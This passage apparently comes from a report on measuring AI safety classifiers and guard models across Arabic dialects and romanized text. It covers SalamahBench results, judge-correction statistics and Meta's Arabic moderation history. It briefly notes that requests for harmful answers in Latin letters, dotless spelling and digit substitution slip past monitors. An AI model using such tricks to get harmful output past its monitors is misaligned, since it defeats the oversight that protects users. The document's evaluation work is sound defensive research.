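This method is attractive for dialects because a chatbot that can give working instructions in Moroccan Arabic must represent their meaning somewhere, even if a separate guard model was never trained on that dialect. The results with ciphers also suggest that the method can work despite unusual spelling, so it might work on romanized text too.

But the method depends on how well the chatbot handles the dialect. If the activations for a Moroccan sentence differ from those for the same sentence in English, a classifier trained on English activations may fail, just as CREST would. *OMNIGUARD* lists this dependence among its limitations. The reported tests are on prompts, so they don't show whether the method works as well on replies. A company that builds or hosts its own model can use the method, but a customer who uses a closed model over the internet has no access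 to the activations.

A good test would be to run such a classifier on SalamahBench's six versions of each prompt, or BanglaShield's three, and compare the scores. Because the meaning stays the same across versions, a drop in score would show how far the activations depend on dialect or script. SalamahBench has only harmful prompts, so the test would need harmless ones as well.

### Spending 2,000 labels on one dialect

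Suppose a team runs a chatbot in Morocco, has a guard model it can retrain, and can pay for 2,000 labels from Moroccan speakers. The team wants to monitor replies in Arabic script and in Arabizi. It could reasonably use the labels as follows.

| Use | Replies or examples | Labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Testing on replies in Arabic script | 300 | 654 |
| Testing on romanized replies | 200 | 436 |
| Training on replies in the dialect | 700 | 700 |
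| Checking machine-made training examples | 210 | 210 |
| Labelling romanized replies for training | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 2,000 |

More than half of the labels go to testing because the team can't choose between the routes without test results. None of the four systems has a published score for Moroccan replies, and scores on familiar tests can be misleading. In one comparison with human labels, PolyGuard caught only 6.7 percent of unsafe Arabic responses.

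Each test reply needs more than one label, because labelling errors in the test set distort every comparison based on it. Two speakers label each reply, and a third decides when they disagree. If each speaker is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the first two disagree on 18 percent of replies. The final label is right 97 percent of the time, the same as if three speakers labelled every reply, but this method needs an average of 2.18 labels per reply instead of 3.

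The tests are small but large enough for the decisions at hand. If half of the 200 romanized replies are harmful and the monitor misses 20 of those 100, the true miss rate is probably between 12 and 28 percent. (The margin is 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 100), or about 8 points.) A test this size can't show which of two good monitors is better, but it would easily reveal a jump like PolyGuard's on romanized Bangla. Estimating the false-alarm rate takes more harmless text than the test contains. The team can estimate it well by counting how many ordinary conversations the monitor flags, since nearly all of them are harmless.

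The team should build the test before training anything. The team can then use it to compare the guard model on the original replies, the same model on English translations, and a version retrained on machine-generated Moroccan examples. If translation into English is clearly best and the added delay is tolerable, the team may not need to train a new classifier.

If the team does train a classifier, 700 labels are too few to train on alone. The MuDAS encoders had about 1,500 comments per dialect and reached a macro-F1 of only about 0.75. The labels should therefore supplement a larger set of translated or synthetic examples. PolyGuard's experiments suggest that real conversations are more useful per example than translations, so the 700 should be actual replies from the chatbot, with one label each. Many should be harmless replies on dangerous subjects, such as advice on avoiding fraud, because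 HaloGuard's results in Hindi show how frequent false alarms can become. The rest should cover local harms that no translated dataset contains. None of the 700 may appear in the test set.

For the 210 checks, a speaker reads machine-made examples and judges whether each is really Moroccan and still as harmful or harmless as labelled. A second model may not be able to do this, as HaloGuard's trouble with Amharic shows. If 21 of the 210 fail, the true failure rate is probably between 6 and 14 percent, and the team might try another translator before training on 50,000 such examples.

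A program can romanize the labelled Moroccan examples for training, so the romanized versions don't need new labels. BanglaShield's joint training uses a similar method. The test set still needs romanized replies with their own labels, because a test set made by the same program would have the same spelling patterns as the training data.

The split should change with the team's circumstances. If its logs show that almost nobody writes in Arabizi, most of the 436 labels for romanized replies should go to the main test. If the team can't retrain its guard model, the 910 labels for training and checking are better used for testing. They would cover about 417 more replies, enough to set separate thresholds for the two scripts and to see which kinds of harm the guard misses.

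## Measuring a classifier where few people can check it

A test like the one planned for Morocco takes hundreds of labels from people who speak the dialect. If an operator that serves many languages relies instead on one score for all its traffic, or on another language model's labels, the results can look good even when the classifier fails on a dialect or on romanized text.

### What an average hides

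Suppose 98 percent of a chatbot's harmful outputs are in standard text, and the monitor catches 95 percent of them. The other 2 percent are romanized, and the monitor catches 40 percent of those. Overall it catches 0.98 × 95 + 0.02 × 40, or 93.9 percent. If it caught no romanized outputs at all, the total would still be 93.1 percent.

The 2 percent can also change. Someone who discovers that harmful answers get through in Latin letters can ask for all of them in Latin letters, and the monitor will then catch 40 percent of them.

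A high score on a small group of test items is weak evidence of how a model performs on the rest. *PolyRoute* (2026) tests programs that decide how to handle a user's request, and includes 156 romanized and code-mixed items. One model fine-tuned from an English base matched the best score on these items, 96.2 percent, but reached only 73.6 percent on text in native scripts.

When harmful outputs are rare, most of a monitor's flags can be false alarms. Suppose 100 of a million outputs are harmful, and a monitor catches 70 percent of them with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. It flags 70 harmful outputs and 9,999 harmless ones, so only 0.7 percent of its flags are correct. Reviewing them all at a minute each would take 168 hours. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent would raise the share of correct flags to 6.5 percent, while catching 90 harmful outputs instead of 70 would leave it below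 1 percent.

The misses are even harder to find. The 30 missed outputs are among 989,931 that the monitor passed, or about one in 33,000. A speaker who read 1,000 of the passed outputs at random would have a 3 percent chance of seeing a miss. Testers therefore have to provoke harmful outputs to measure the miss rate.

### One threshold, several error rates

A score of 0.5 can mean different things in two language varieties. The invented figures below show two ways a classifier can do worse on romanized text.

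| Text | Threshold | Harmful outputs caught | Harmless outputs flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | 0.5 | 90% | 5% |
| Romanized, all scores lower | 0.5 | 45% | 1% |
| Romanized, all scores lower | 0.2 | 85% | 6% |
| Romanized, scores overlap | 0.5 | 45% | 25% |
| Romanized, scores overlap | 0.2 | 85% | 65% |

A lower threshold solves most of the problem if the classifier merely gives romanized text lower scores, but no threshold will help if harmful and harmless texts get similar scores. Researchers measure this overlap with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A classifier that guesses has an AUC of 0.5.

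*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) found both problems in a multilingual toxicity classifier. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flagged 39 to 62 percent of harmless texts, depending on the language, and missed 19 to 54 percent of implicit hate. The paper concludes that score calibration in each language determines which error its speakers face. But the AUC was only 0.52 to 0.64, so changing the thresholds would mostly reduce one error by increasing the other. The smallest Qwen3Guard did somewhat better, with an AUC of 0.54 to 0.73, and was weakest in romanized Hindi and Arabic.

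A single threshold may not suit every language even when F1 scores are similar, because the same F1 can come from different mixes of misses and false alarms. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports an average F1 of 0.88 for both prompts and responses in 11 languages, and takes the small gap between the prompt and response scores as a sign of a well-calibrated threshold. But when Kabir and colleagues romanized their Bangla prompts, IndicGuard's miss rate doubled and its false-alarm rate fell by more than half. Lower harm scores for all romanized prompts would produce that pattern, so a lower threshold for text in Latin letters might recover part of the loss.

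*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) warns that a system whose thresholds were checked only in English makes less reliable decisions for speakers of smaller languages and gives them no sign of it. The paper recommends reporting calibration for each language before launch. Scores from guardrails that follow a written policy also vary with the language of the policy. Pakzad (2026), in *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, reports that such guardrails gave different scores when the same policy was written in English and in Farsi.

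### How many labelled items a test needs

Estimating a miss rate p to within a margin m, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ m² harmful items.

| Expected miss rate | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 3 points |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 35 | 139 | 385 |
| 20% | 62 | 246 | 683 |
| 50% | 97 | 385 | 1,068 |

These numbers are for one variety. Measuring a miss rate of about 20 percent to within 5 points in each of six varieties takes 1,476 harmful items, and doing so for each of twelve kinds of harm takes 17,712. Most tests therefore have wide margins of error for a given harm in a given dialect.

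Even if a classifier catches all n harmful items in a small sample, its true miss rate could be as high as about 3/n, or about 9 percent for 33 items.

Comparing two classifiers requires even more test items. On *PolyRoute*'s 156 romanized and code-mixed items, an English model scored 84.6 percent and a multilingual one scored 79.5 percent, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.134).

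Pairing makes comparisons between dialects more efficient. If every prompt exists in both MSA and Egyptian Arabic, only the prompts whose result changes between the two matter. If dialect made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way. Five changes would all go in the same direction by chance 6.25 percent of the time (2 × 0.5⁵), and six would do so 3.1 percent of the time. At the usual 5 percent threshold, a comparison with fewer than six changed prompts therefore can't show a statistically significant difference.

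### SalamahBench and its Dialect Shift

SalamahBench uses this paired design. With their five dialect versions, its 8,270 harmful MSA prompts make 49,620 in all.

Abdelnasser and colleagues took most of the prompts from nine existing datasets and added 100 about defamation. Two language models screened the prompts, and people settled the models' disagreements, confirmed that each prompt was harmful and checked its category. Two native speakers independently labelled a sample of 500 prompts and agreed on harmfulness 94.4 percent of the time (kappa 0.82). One person labelled each remaining prompt.

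The categories are eleven of the twelve from MLCommons. The team left out specialized advice because guard models can't reliably detect whether an answer has an adequate disclaimer. An "Others" group holds another 3,503 prompts that fit none of the eleven.

To test a chatbot, the team gave it every prompt and had the largest Qwen3Guard label the responses, counting "controversial" as unsafe. They calculated the share of unsafe responses in each of the eleven categories and averaged the shares. Dialect Shift is this average for a dialect minus the average for MSA, so a positive number means the chatbot is less safe in the dialect. The table gives the averages for three Arabic language models, with the mean shift over the five dialects and its 95 percent margin.

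| Model | MSA | Saudi | Moroccan | Syrian | Lebanese | Egyptian | Mean Dialect Shift (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ALLaM 2 | 7.4% | 6.2% | 8.3% | 6.6% | 6.4% | 5.8% | −0.8 ± 0.9 |
| Fanar 2 | 11.4% | 12.9% | 12.5% | 12.7% | 13.6% | 12.9% | +1.5 ± 1.1 |
| Karnak 1 | 21.5% | 24.1% | 25.9% | 25.7% | 26.6% | 24.8% | +3.9 ± 1.2 |

The effect of dialect depends on the model. Karnak was clearly less safe in every dialect, while ALLaM's mean shift can't be distinguished from zero. Qwen 3.8, a general multilingual model, had the lowest average in MSA, 1.3 percent, but rose to between 3.4 and 5.9 percent in the dialects, so a good result in MSA doesn't guarantee a small shift.

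ALLaM's mean combines large changes in opposite directions across categories. Its unsafe share for weapons fell from 19.5 percent in MSA to an average of 11.4 percent in the dialects. For intellectual property, such as requests for the full text of a copyrighted book, it rose from 22.9 percent to between 28.3 and 40.4 percent. Abdelnasser and colleagues show such differences by subtracting a model's Dialect Shift from the change in each category. Karnak's unsafe share for weapons rose by 16.5 points in Lebanese, 11.4 points more than its Dialect Shift in that dialect.

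Equal weighting also gives small categories a lot of influence. Intellectual property has 166 prompts and hate has 1,046, so one intellectual property prompt counts about six times as much as one hate prompt. Qwen 3.8's unsafe share for intellectual property rose by between 14.5 and 30.1 points, which alone adds 1.3 to 2.7 points to its Dialect Shift. An operator worried mainly about weapons should look at the weapons category instead of the overall shift. The "Others" group, 42 percent of the benchmark, doesn't count towards the shift.

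A model wrote the dialect versions, so the measured shift may differ from the shift with real users. Native speakers checked only a sample of the Egyptian translations, which they scored 4.98 out of 5 for preserving the harmful intent and 4.59 for authentic dialect. In a trial of the translation method, Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the output 98.6 out of 100 for naturalness, but the translator was also a Gemini model. The real shift may be larger if the model's Moroccan is closer to MSA than what Moroccans write, but part of the measured shift may be an artefact if the translations contain phrases that no Moroccan would use.

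SalamahBench has no Arabizi. Its lack of harmless prompts also means that a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score.

The most important limit for output monitors is that the chatbots hardly ever replied in dialect. Annotators labelled 1,418 of the 1,440 responses they examined (98.5 percent) as MSA, so Fanar's MSA answer to the question about a fake antivirus program seems typical of these models. Dialect Shift is easier to interpret because the guard model nearly always received MSA responses, whatever the dialect of the prompt. But this also means that SalamahBench doesn't test how well guard models handle responses in dialect.

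### Checking the guard models against people

Every figure in the Dialect Shift table depends on Qwen3Guard's labels, which the team checked against human labels on the 1,440 responses. The team took 20 responses for each combination of the six varieties and twelve groups (the eleven categories and "Others"), with equal numbers from each chatbot. Two experts labelled each response, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed on whether a response was safe in 85.8 percent of cases (kappa 0.71). Under the final labels, 610 responses were unsafe.

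The next table compares three guard models, and a majority vote among them, with the human labels. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the paper's accuracy and recall figures. The last three columns give the share of each chatbot's 49,620 responses that the guard flagged as unsafe.

| Guard model | Unsafe responses caught | False-alarm rate | ALLaM 2 | Fanar 2 | Karnak 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
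| Qwen3Guard | 89.0% | 18% | 4.4% | 9.2% | 19.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 23.4% | 4% | 1.5% | 2.7% | 8.8% |
| PolyGuard | 6.7% | 3% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Majority vote | 28.5% | 3% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 6.9% |

PolyGuard flagged only 41 of the 610 unsafe responses. Its accuracy was 59.0 percent, hardly better than the 57.6 percent it would have scored by labeling every response safe. The share of unsafe responses it flagged was highest for hate, at 16.7 percent, and lowest for intellectual property, at 1.4 percent.

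Choosing PolyGuard would also reverse the ranking of the chatbots. Karnak is the least safe of the three according to the other guards but the safest according to PolyGuard. A developer who used only PolyGuard would report that 0.8 percent of Karnak's responses were unsafe and could not detect the problem from that figure.

The majority vote didn't help much. Qwen3Guard caught most of the unsafe responses, but the two weaker guards usually outvoted it.

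PolyGuard's result may partly reflect how Abdelnasser and colleagues used it. They describe these guards as able to judge a response without its prompt, but PolyGuard was trained on prompts and responses together. If it received only the response, it may have missed harm that was clear only from the prompt. FanarGuard, which always receives both, didn't do well either. On 120 of the responses, it was 84.2 percent accurate but caught only 7 of the 24 unsafe ones. With so few unsafe responses, its true catch rate could be anywhere from 15 to 49 percent.

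The sample probably makes all the catch rates look too high. To get enough unsafe responses, the team aimed to draw half the sample from responses that at least one guard had flagged and half from responses that none had. Flagged responses are much rarer than that overall, so the sample contains too few of the unsafe responses that every guard missed. The sampling also inflates the false-alarm rates. Qwen3Guard flagged only 4.4 percent of all ALLaM's responses, so it can't really have flagged 18 percent of the harmless ones. The check is good evidence that Qwen3Guard catches far more than PolyGuard on this material, but weak evidence that it catches 89 percent of unsafe responses.

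The three chatbots classified the same responses poorly. Their labels (refusal, safe, controversial or unsafe) matched the human labels 47 to 59 percent of the time. Fanar's labels matched on 65.6 percent of Karnak's responses but only 38.3 percent of its own.

### Seven chatbots and one judge

Zaghouani and colleagues also gave seven language models 500 prompts from the ArabicDialectSafety test set, spread across dialects and kinds of harm. They then used GPT-5.2 to label each response safe or unsafe.

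| Model | Unsafe responses out of 500 | Unsafe rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o mini | 23 | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 2.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 8 | 1.6% |
| Fanar 2 | 5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 1 | 0.2% |

All the rates are below 5 percent, and Zaghouani and colleagues conclude that these models generally handle harmful dialectal requests well. To check GPT-5.2's labels, one person relabelled 242 of the responses. GPT-5.2's labels matched this person's on 77.7 percent of them, with a kappa of 0.44, and it tended to label responses safe when the person labelled them unsafe. They therefore describe the rates as conservative.

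They may be far too low. An agreement of 77.7 percent means about 54 disagreements. If in all of them the person alone chose "unsafe", a kappa of 0.44 implies roughly these counts:

| | GPT-5.2: unsafe | GPT-5.2: safe | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Person: unsafe | 33 | 54 | 87 |
| Person: safe | 0 | 155 | 155 |
| Total | 33 | 209 | 242 |

On these counts, GPT-5.2 flagged 38 percent of the responses that the person considered unsafe. The share would be higher if some of the disagreements were over responses that GPT-5.2 flagged and the person considered safe. But it can't be more than about 54 percent, because GPT-5.2 flagged only 60 responses in the whole experiment. Depending on how the disagreements split, roughly 19 to 26 percent of the responses that GPT-5.2 passed were unsafe in the person's judgment. If that were true of all the responses it passed, the real unsafe rate would be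 around 20 percent or more.

That isn't a reliable estimate, because the 242 responses can't be a simple random sample. GPT-5.2 flagged 1.7 percent of all the responses, or about 4 in 242, and so few flags couldn't produce both an agreement of 77.7 percent and a kappa of 0.44. The sample must have included extra flagged responses, and perhaps borderline ones. The person may also have been unusually strict, and nobody labelled the responses a second time to check. Still, "below 5 percent" is how often GPT-5.2 flagged a response, and the true rate could be several times higher.

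The ranking is somewhat more reliable than the rates. The gap between 23 unsafe responses and 1 is too large to be chance, although it could still reflect the judge's blind spots. The gap between 3 and 1 could easily be chance. The results also aren't divided by dialect, so they don't show whether any model does worse in Moroccan than in MSA.

A model's measured unsafe rate can depend heavily on the test. Fanar 2's was 1.0 percent here and 9.2 percent in SalamahBench when Qwen3Guard did the labelling. The two tests used different prompts as well as different judges, so we can't tell from these figures which judge is more accurate.

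### What an automatic judge can establish

If people have measured a judge's errors, a simple formula can correct its results. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply one that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For harmful responses, it becomes:

true harmful share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

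Suppose a judge flags 4 percent of responses, catches half of the harmful ones and has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The corrected share of harmful responses is 3 ÷ 49, or 6.1 percent. If the false-alarm rate is really 3 percent, the corrected share is 1 ÷ 47, or 2.1 percent. When harm is rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate changes the estimate a great deal.

The correction is unreliable for a very weak judge. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), it becomes unstable when its denominator, the judge's catch rate minus its false-alarm rate, is small. PolyGuard's catch rate on the SalamahBench responses was only about 4 points above its false-alarm rate, so an error of one point in the flagged share would move the corrected result by about 24 points. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of customer-service-style agents that caught about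 a fifth of known defects. By the paper's rough calculation, if such a judge flags 10 percent of cases, the true rate could be 29 to 56 percent. If it flags nothing, the true rate can't be bounded without human labels.

The formula also assumes that the judge has the same error rates in the human-labelled sample as in the full set. Oversampling harmful items does not violate this assumption, but selecting items by the judge's own flags does. With the error rates from SalamahBench's balanced sample, the formula estimates a negative share of harmful responses for ALLaM.

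Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 human-labelled items are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. The corrected rate in that example is zero, so the interval can't extend below it. With the same judge and a true rate of 50 percent, their formula requires about 640 human-labelled items. Having the judge label more responses doesn't reduce this number.

Some judges do agree well with native speakers. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a language model and human annotators used the same scoring guidelines to label responses safe or unsafe, and reached a kappa of 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi. Judges also don't always flag too few responses. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), people called 136 of 300 responses in ten languages unsafe, while GPT-4o called 150 unsafe. Similar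 totals are weaker evidence of agreement than a kappa, because GPT-4o and the people could have flagged different responses.

Good results in one language don't show that a classifier works in another, and many researchers never check accuracy in the language they are studying. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used language models as judges. Twenty-three compared the judge's labels with human or reference labels in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. Eight made no such comparison, and three of those judged text in under-resourced languages. One study translated an English test into Arabic and relied on evidence from English that the judge was reliable.

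A second LLM judge is a poor substitute for human labels. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), judges are reasonably consistent with themselves but often disagree with one another, especially about cultural sensitivity. They agree more on visible features, such as whether a response is a refusal. If two judges both misread Moroccan Arabic, their agreement doesn't show that their label is correct.

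A judge is most useful for deciding which responses people should read. Suppose it labels 10,000 responses in a dialect, flagging 500 and passing 9,500, and speakers can check only 400. If they read 100 of the flagged responses and find 60 harmful, the full 500 contain about 300 harmful responses. If they read 300 of the passed responses and find 6 harmful, the 9,500 contain about 190. The judge therefore flagged about 300 of 490 harmful responses, or 61 percent. Counting only the harmful responses in the sample would give 60 of 66, or 91 percent.

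*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends weighting labels this way, in inverse proportion to their chance of being selected. This requires choosing responses at random within each group and recording the group sizes. The result is still uncertain because it depends on six responses. The true share of harmful responses among those the judge passed could be from 0.9 to 4.3 percent, which puts the catch rate between about 42 and 77 percent. Further labels should therefore go mainly to responses that the judge passed.

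## Wrongful removals and missed harm: Arabic moderation on social media platforms

Facebook and Instagram have run classifiers on live Arabic posts for years, and many users in Palestine and North Africa complain that the platforms delete harmless posts and leave abuse up. A classifier that performs poorly on a dialect can cause either error. But the policy may forbid a post that most speakers consider harmless, in which case even a perfect classifier would remove it. The classifier may also pass a doubtful post to a human reviewer who doesn't understand it. Most public evidence doesn't separate these three causes.

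### BSR's review of May 2021

In the spring of 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem led to an eleven-day war between Israel and Hamas. Palestinians reported that Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, were removing or hiding their posts. The Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on disputed moderation decisions by Meta, recommended an outside review of the company's Arabic and Hebrew moderation. Meta commissioned the review from BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), a consultancy and network of companies. *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta’s Impacts in Israel and Palestine* (Allison-Hope, Vaughan and Andersen, 2022) presents the results.

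BSR interviewed Meta's staff and people affected by the conflict, examined internal data on moderation cases in both languages, and reviewed individual removals and account restrictions. It did not try to estimate how much content Meta should have removed, because nobody knew how many posts from Israel and Palestine broke the rules. It also judged Meta's data not good enough to publish in detail, so it reported which language had more of each error but not how much more.

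Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content than Hebrew content per user, but it also left up Arabic posts that incited violence against Israelis. In Hebrew, missed harm was the larger problem, although Meta wrongly removed some Israeli posts too.

At the time, Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. That alone could produce much of the difference between the two languages, since without a classifier no posts are flagged automatically, rightly or wrongly. The comparison with Hebrew is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the Arabic classifier was. Meta had also lost Hebrew-speaking employees and contract moderators in the weeks before the crisis.

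BSR considered the Arabic classifiers "likely less accurate" for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects, because the dialect is less common and because the classifiers learned from the decisions of human reviewers, some of whom probably didn't know it. BSR also suspected that Meta had sent Arabic posts to reviewers who spoke other dialects. It listed both problems as possible causes for Meta to investigate, not as measured results.

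Better routing can reduce wrongful removals as much as a better classifier can. The invented figures below are for 10,000 harmless posts, with a human reviewing every post the classifier flags.

| Situation | Posts flagged | Flags that reviewers wrongly confirm | Posts wrongly removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At the start | 500 | 30% | 150 |
| Classifier raises half as many false alarms | 250 | 30% | 75 |
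| Reviewers make half as many mistakes | 500 | 15% | 75 |

An outsider who sees only the last column can't tell which part of the system improved.

Meta's rules on dangerous organizations also contributed. These rules, which partly reflect US counterterrorism law, banned praise of listed groups, including Hamas, and made no exception for praise of a group's work as a government. Because Hamas governs Gaza, a Gazan who thanked a ministry for repairing a road could break a rule that an Israeli would have little occasion to break. These violations carried heavier penalties than most. A wrongful removal could reduce the visibility of the user's other posts, and the penalty remained unless the user appealed.

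Some failures that could look to users like censorship by a classifier had causes unrelated to interpreting Arabic. A worker at one of Meta's contractors copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, and added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags. This hid the hashtag from search results, although people were using it to refer to the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam. Technical faults on Instagram also reduced the reach of some stories worldwide on May 5 and 6, and during the crisis Meta deliberately limited the spread of repeatedly reshared posts.

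### What Meta changed

Meta (2022) agreed to carry out ten of BSR's 21 recommendations and parts of four others. It promised to study six and rejected one, and said that its response did not mean it accepted the findings. By then it had launched a Hebrew classifier and required its own staff to approve new blocked keywords.

BSR had also asked Meta to assess whether to build a "dialect-specific Arabic classifier". Meta described a tool that would identify a post's dialect so that the right reviewer could read it, although the phrase could also mean a classifier trained to recognize harm in Palestinian Arabic. Meta (2023) marked the recommendation complete and announced that it would add dialect identification to its systems. "Complete" was a fair description because BSR had asked only for an assessment, but it doesn't mean that Meta had a better harm classifier for any dialect.

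The routing system took longer. Meta reviewed two years of data and concluded that routing by dialect would make its moderation of severe Arabic content more precise. According to Meta (2025), the system went live in November 2024 and sends posts to the moderators most likely to understand the dialect. Meta expects this to reduce errors, but its update includes no error rates from before or after the change. Meta's description of the system also doesn't mention Arabizi, which standard language identification tools have failed to recognize as Arabic.

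Meta now counts 16 of the 21 recommendations as fully implemented, though its definition of "complete" includes partial implementation. It dropped a plan to track hateful content, such as antisemitic or Islamophobic posts, by target because of limited resources.

Meta (2024) also replaced the ban on "praise" of dangerous organizations with a narrower ban on "glorification", and allowed more discussion of elections, peace agreements and human rights. This could reduce removals of harmless posts even if the classifier does not improve. It could also make old training data misleading, because a post that reviewers correctly labelled as a violation in 2021 may now be allowed.

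Two years after the BSR report, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 called Meta's response insufficient in a statement titled *Israel and Palestine*. It argued that Meta still removed too much content about Palestine while inflammatory Hebrew posts spread widely. Without published error rates, nobody outside Meta can measure how far either side is right.

### Moderators in the Maghreb

Evidence from North Africa supports BSR's suspicion about routing. *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024), a study for the US nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, draws on interviews with six Arabic content moderators, six current or former platform employees and two digital rights advocates. It also uses five focus groups and a survey of 111 users in Tunisia, Morocco and Algeria.

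Moderators for TikTok and Meta told her that they received posts from any Arab country, whatever dialect they themselves spoke. One blamed most mistakes on a poor understanding of the language. A TikTok moderator reviewed about 170 videos a day, with 20 seconds to a minute for each. Mistakes could reduce moderators' pay, but so could working slowly, which gave them little reason to look up an unfamiliar phrase.

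Elswah recommends that moderators judge only content in their own dialect. This is a sensible precaution, although experiments on matching annotators to dialects have had mixed results. Her interviews took place before Meta launched its routing system, so they don't show whether it helped.

TikTok tried to adapt its policy to each region of the Middle East and North Africa, with three sets of rules and slur lists (it later merged two of the regions). A video of a woman in short sleeves was acceptable in Morocco or Lebanon but not in the Gulf. Moderators found the differences confusing, and some experienced ones wrote their own guide for new colleagues. Local rules may suit users better, but a label from one region can then be wrong in another, even if the reviewer understood every word.

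A researcher at a social media company told Elswah that models trained on Moroccan or Algerian Arabic performed worse than those trained on Modern Standard Arabic. Other researchers blamed annotators who didn't speak Maghrebi dialects and a shortage of examples in Arabizi or mixed languages. Content creators had noticed that Instagram instantly hid comments containing "Allah Akbar" ("God is the greatest"). People say the phrase in prayer and in joy, but it can also appear in terrorist material. A researcher suggested that nobody on the development team had known enough to object. That is plausible, but a simple keyword filter would also hide these comments.

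About 41 percent of the survey respondents said a platform had removed or restricted their content, and most of those suspected political reasons. Users also described missed harm. Three quarters had reported content to a platform, and about half of them were dissatisfied with the response, often because the content stayed up. Some organized mass reporting campaigns to get harassment removed. The survey is useful for understanding users' experience, but its sample is too small to show how often platforms make mistakes, and users rarely know whether a person or a program removed their post.

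The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) studied the Maghreb as part of a larger project. It compares the region's dialects with Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua, which also lack the training data needed for accurate models.

### Reclaimed slurs and the word "shaheed"

The causes are easier to tell apart in two Oversight Board rulings. In November 2021 an Instagram account about queer Arab culture posted pictures of Arabic slurs for effeminate men. The caption explained the words in Arabic and English and said the aim was to take away their power to hurt. Meta's policy allowed slurs to be used this way.

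Five moderators reviewed the post in turn after reports and appeals from users. The first left it up, the second removed it, the third restored it, the fourth removed it, and the fifth upheld the removal. According to the Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022), all five were fluent in Arabic. The caption explained the words, so those who ruled against the post probably didn't misunderstand the dialect. They more likely applied the ban on slurs and overlooked the exception, but Meta doesn't ask moderators to record their reasons.

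The Oversight Board recommended translating the moderators' guidance into the Arabic dialects they use. In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing Pictures*, Meta defends guidance in English by saying that it changes constantly and that translations might lag behind or differ in meaning. Wrongful removals also occur outside Arabic. Meta's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) describes five posts, including Greek, Turkish and Spanish ones, that the company removed in error and later restored.

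The dispute over *shaheed*, usually translated as "martyr", was mainly about policy. Meta used to remove posts that applied the word to people on its list of dangerous individuals. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta's Oversight Board urges company to end ban on Arabic word shaheed* reports that the Board advised Meta to remove posts with the word only if they had clear signs of violence or broke another rule. Meta accepted the advice. Under the old rule, a more accurate classifier would have removed more harmless posts, because it would have found more of the posts the rule banned.

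*Who Should Set the Standards?* (Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen, 2025) tried to separate disagreement with Facebook's rules from disagreement with how Facebook applied them. The researchers collected 448 Arabic posts that Facebook had deleted, mostly about the Palestinian-Israeli conflict, and had ten Arab annotators judge each one. About 60 percent of the annotators thought the posts broke none of Facebook's rules, and 71 percent thought they should have stayed up. The difference suggests that some annotators objected to the rules themselves.

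The 60 percent figure can't be taken as Facebook's error rate because users supplied the posts, and people are more likely to keep and share a deleted post if they think the removal was unfair. The annotators could also have read the posts correctly but interpreted the rules differently from Facebook's reviewers. The collection contains only deleted posts, so it provides no evidence about harmful posts that Facebook left up.

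The table summarizes the most likely causes in each case.

| Case | Classifier | Policy | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| More wrongful removals in Arabic than in Hebrew, 2021 | Probably contributed | Contributed | Probably contributed |
| Missed harm in Hebrew, 2021 | None for hostile speech | No clear role | Too few Hebrew speakers |
| Blocking of #AlAqsa | No role | No clear role | Nobody checked the change |
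| Removal of posts with *shaheed* | Secondary | Main cause | Secondary |
| Removal of the post about slurs | No sign of a role | Allowed the post | Main cause |
| Hiding of "Allah Akbar" comments | Suspected | Unknown | Unlikely, because it was instant |

### Changing the spelling to avoid removal

Users who expect a wrongful removal may change how they write. Magdy and colleagues recount that during the 2021 conflict some Arabs revived an ancient way of writing without dots. Many Arabic letters differ only in their dots, so the words بنت ("girl") and بيت ("house") look identical without them. Readers can use context to tell them apart, but computers store a dotless letter as a different character, so a classifier trained on ordinary spelling may have no useful examples of the dotless spelling.

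Elswah's participants also replaced letters with digits, stretched words, and used a watermelon emoji for the Palestinian flag. Some posted random material alongside a sensitive post or avoided certain words. One of her examples of dotless writing is the harmless greeting "blessed Friday".

These changes make the training data less representative of what people now write. They also help people who post real abuse. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* warns that coded hate speech can escape automated systems. In a later case, *Stop "Algospeak" Including Emojis Used for Hate Speech*, the Board overruled Meta's decision to leave up two posts and told the company to audit and periodically update its training data.

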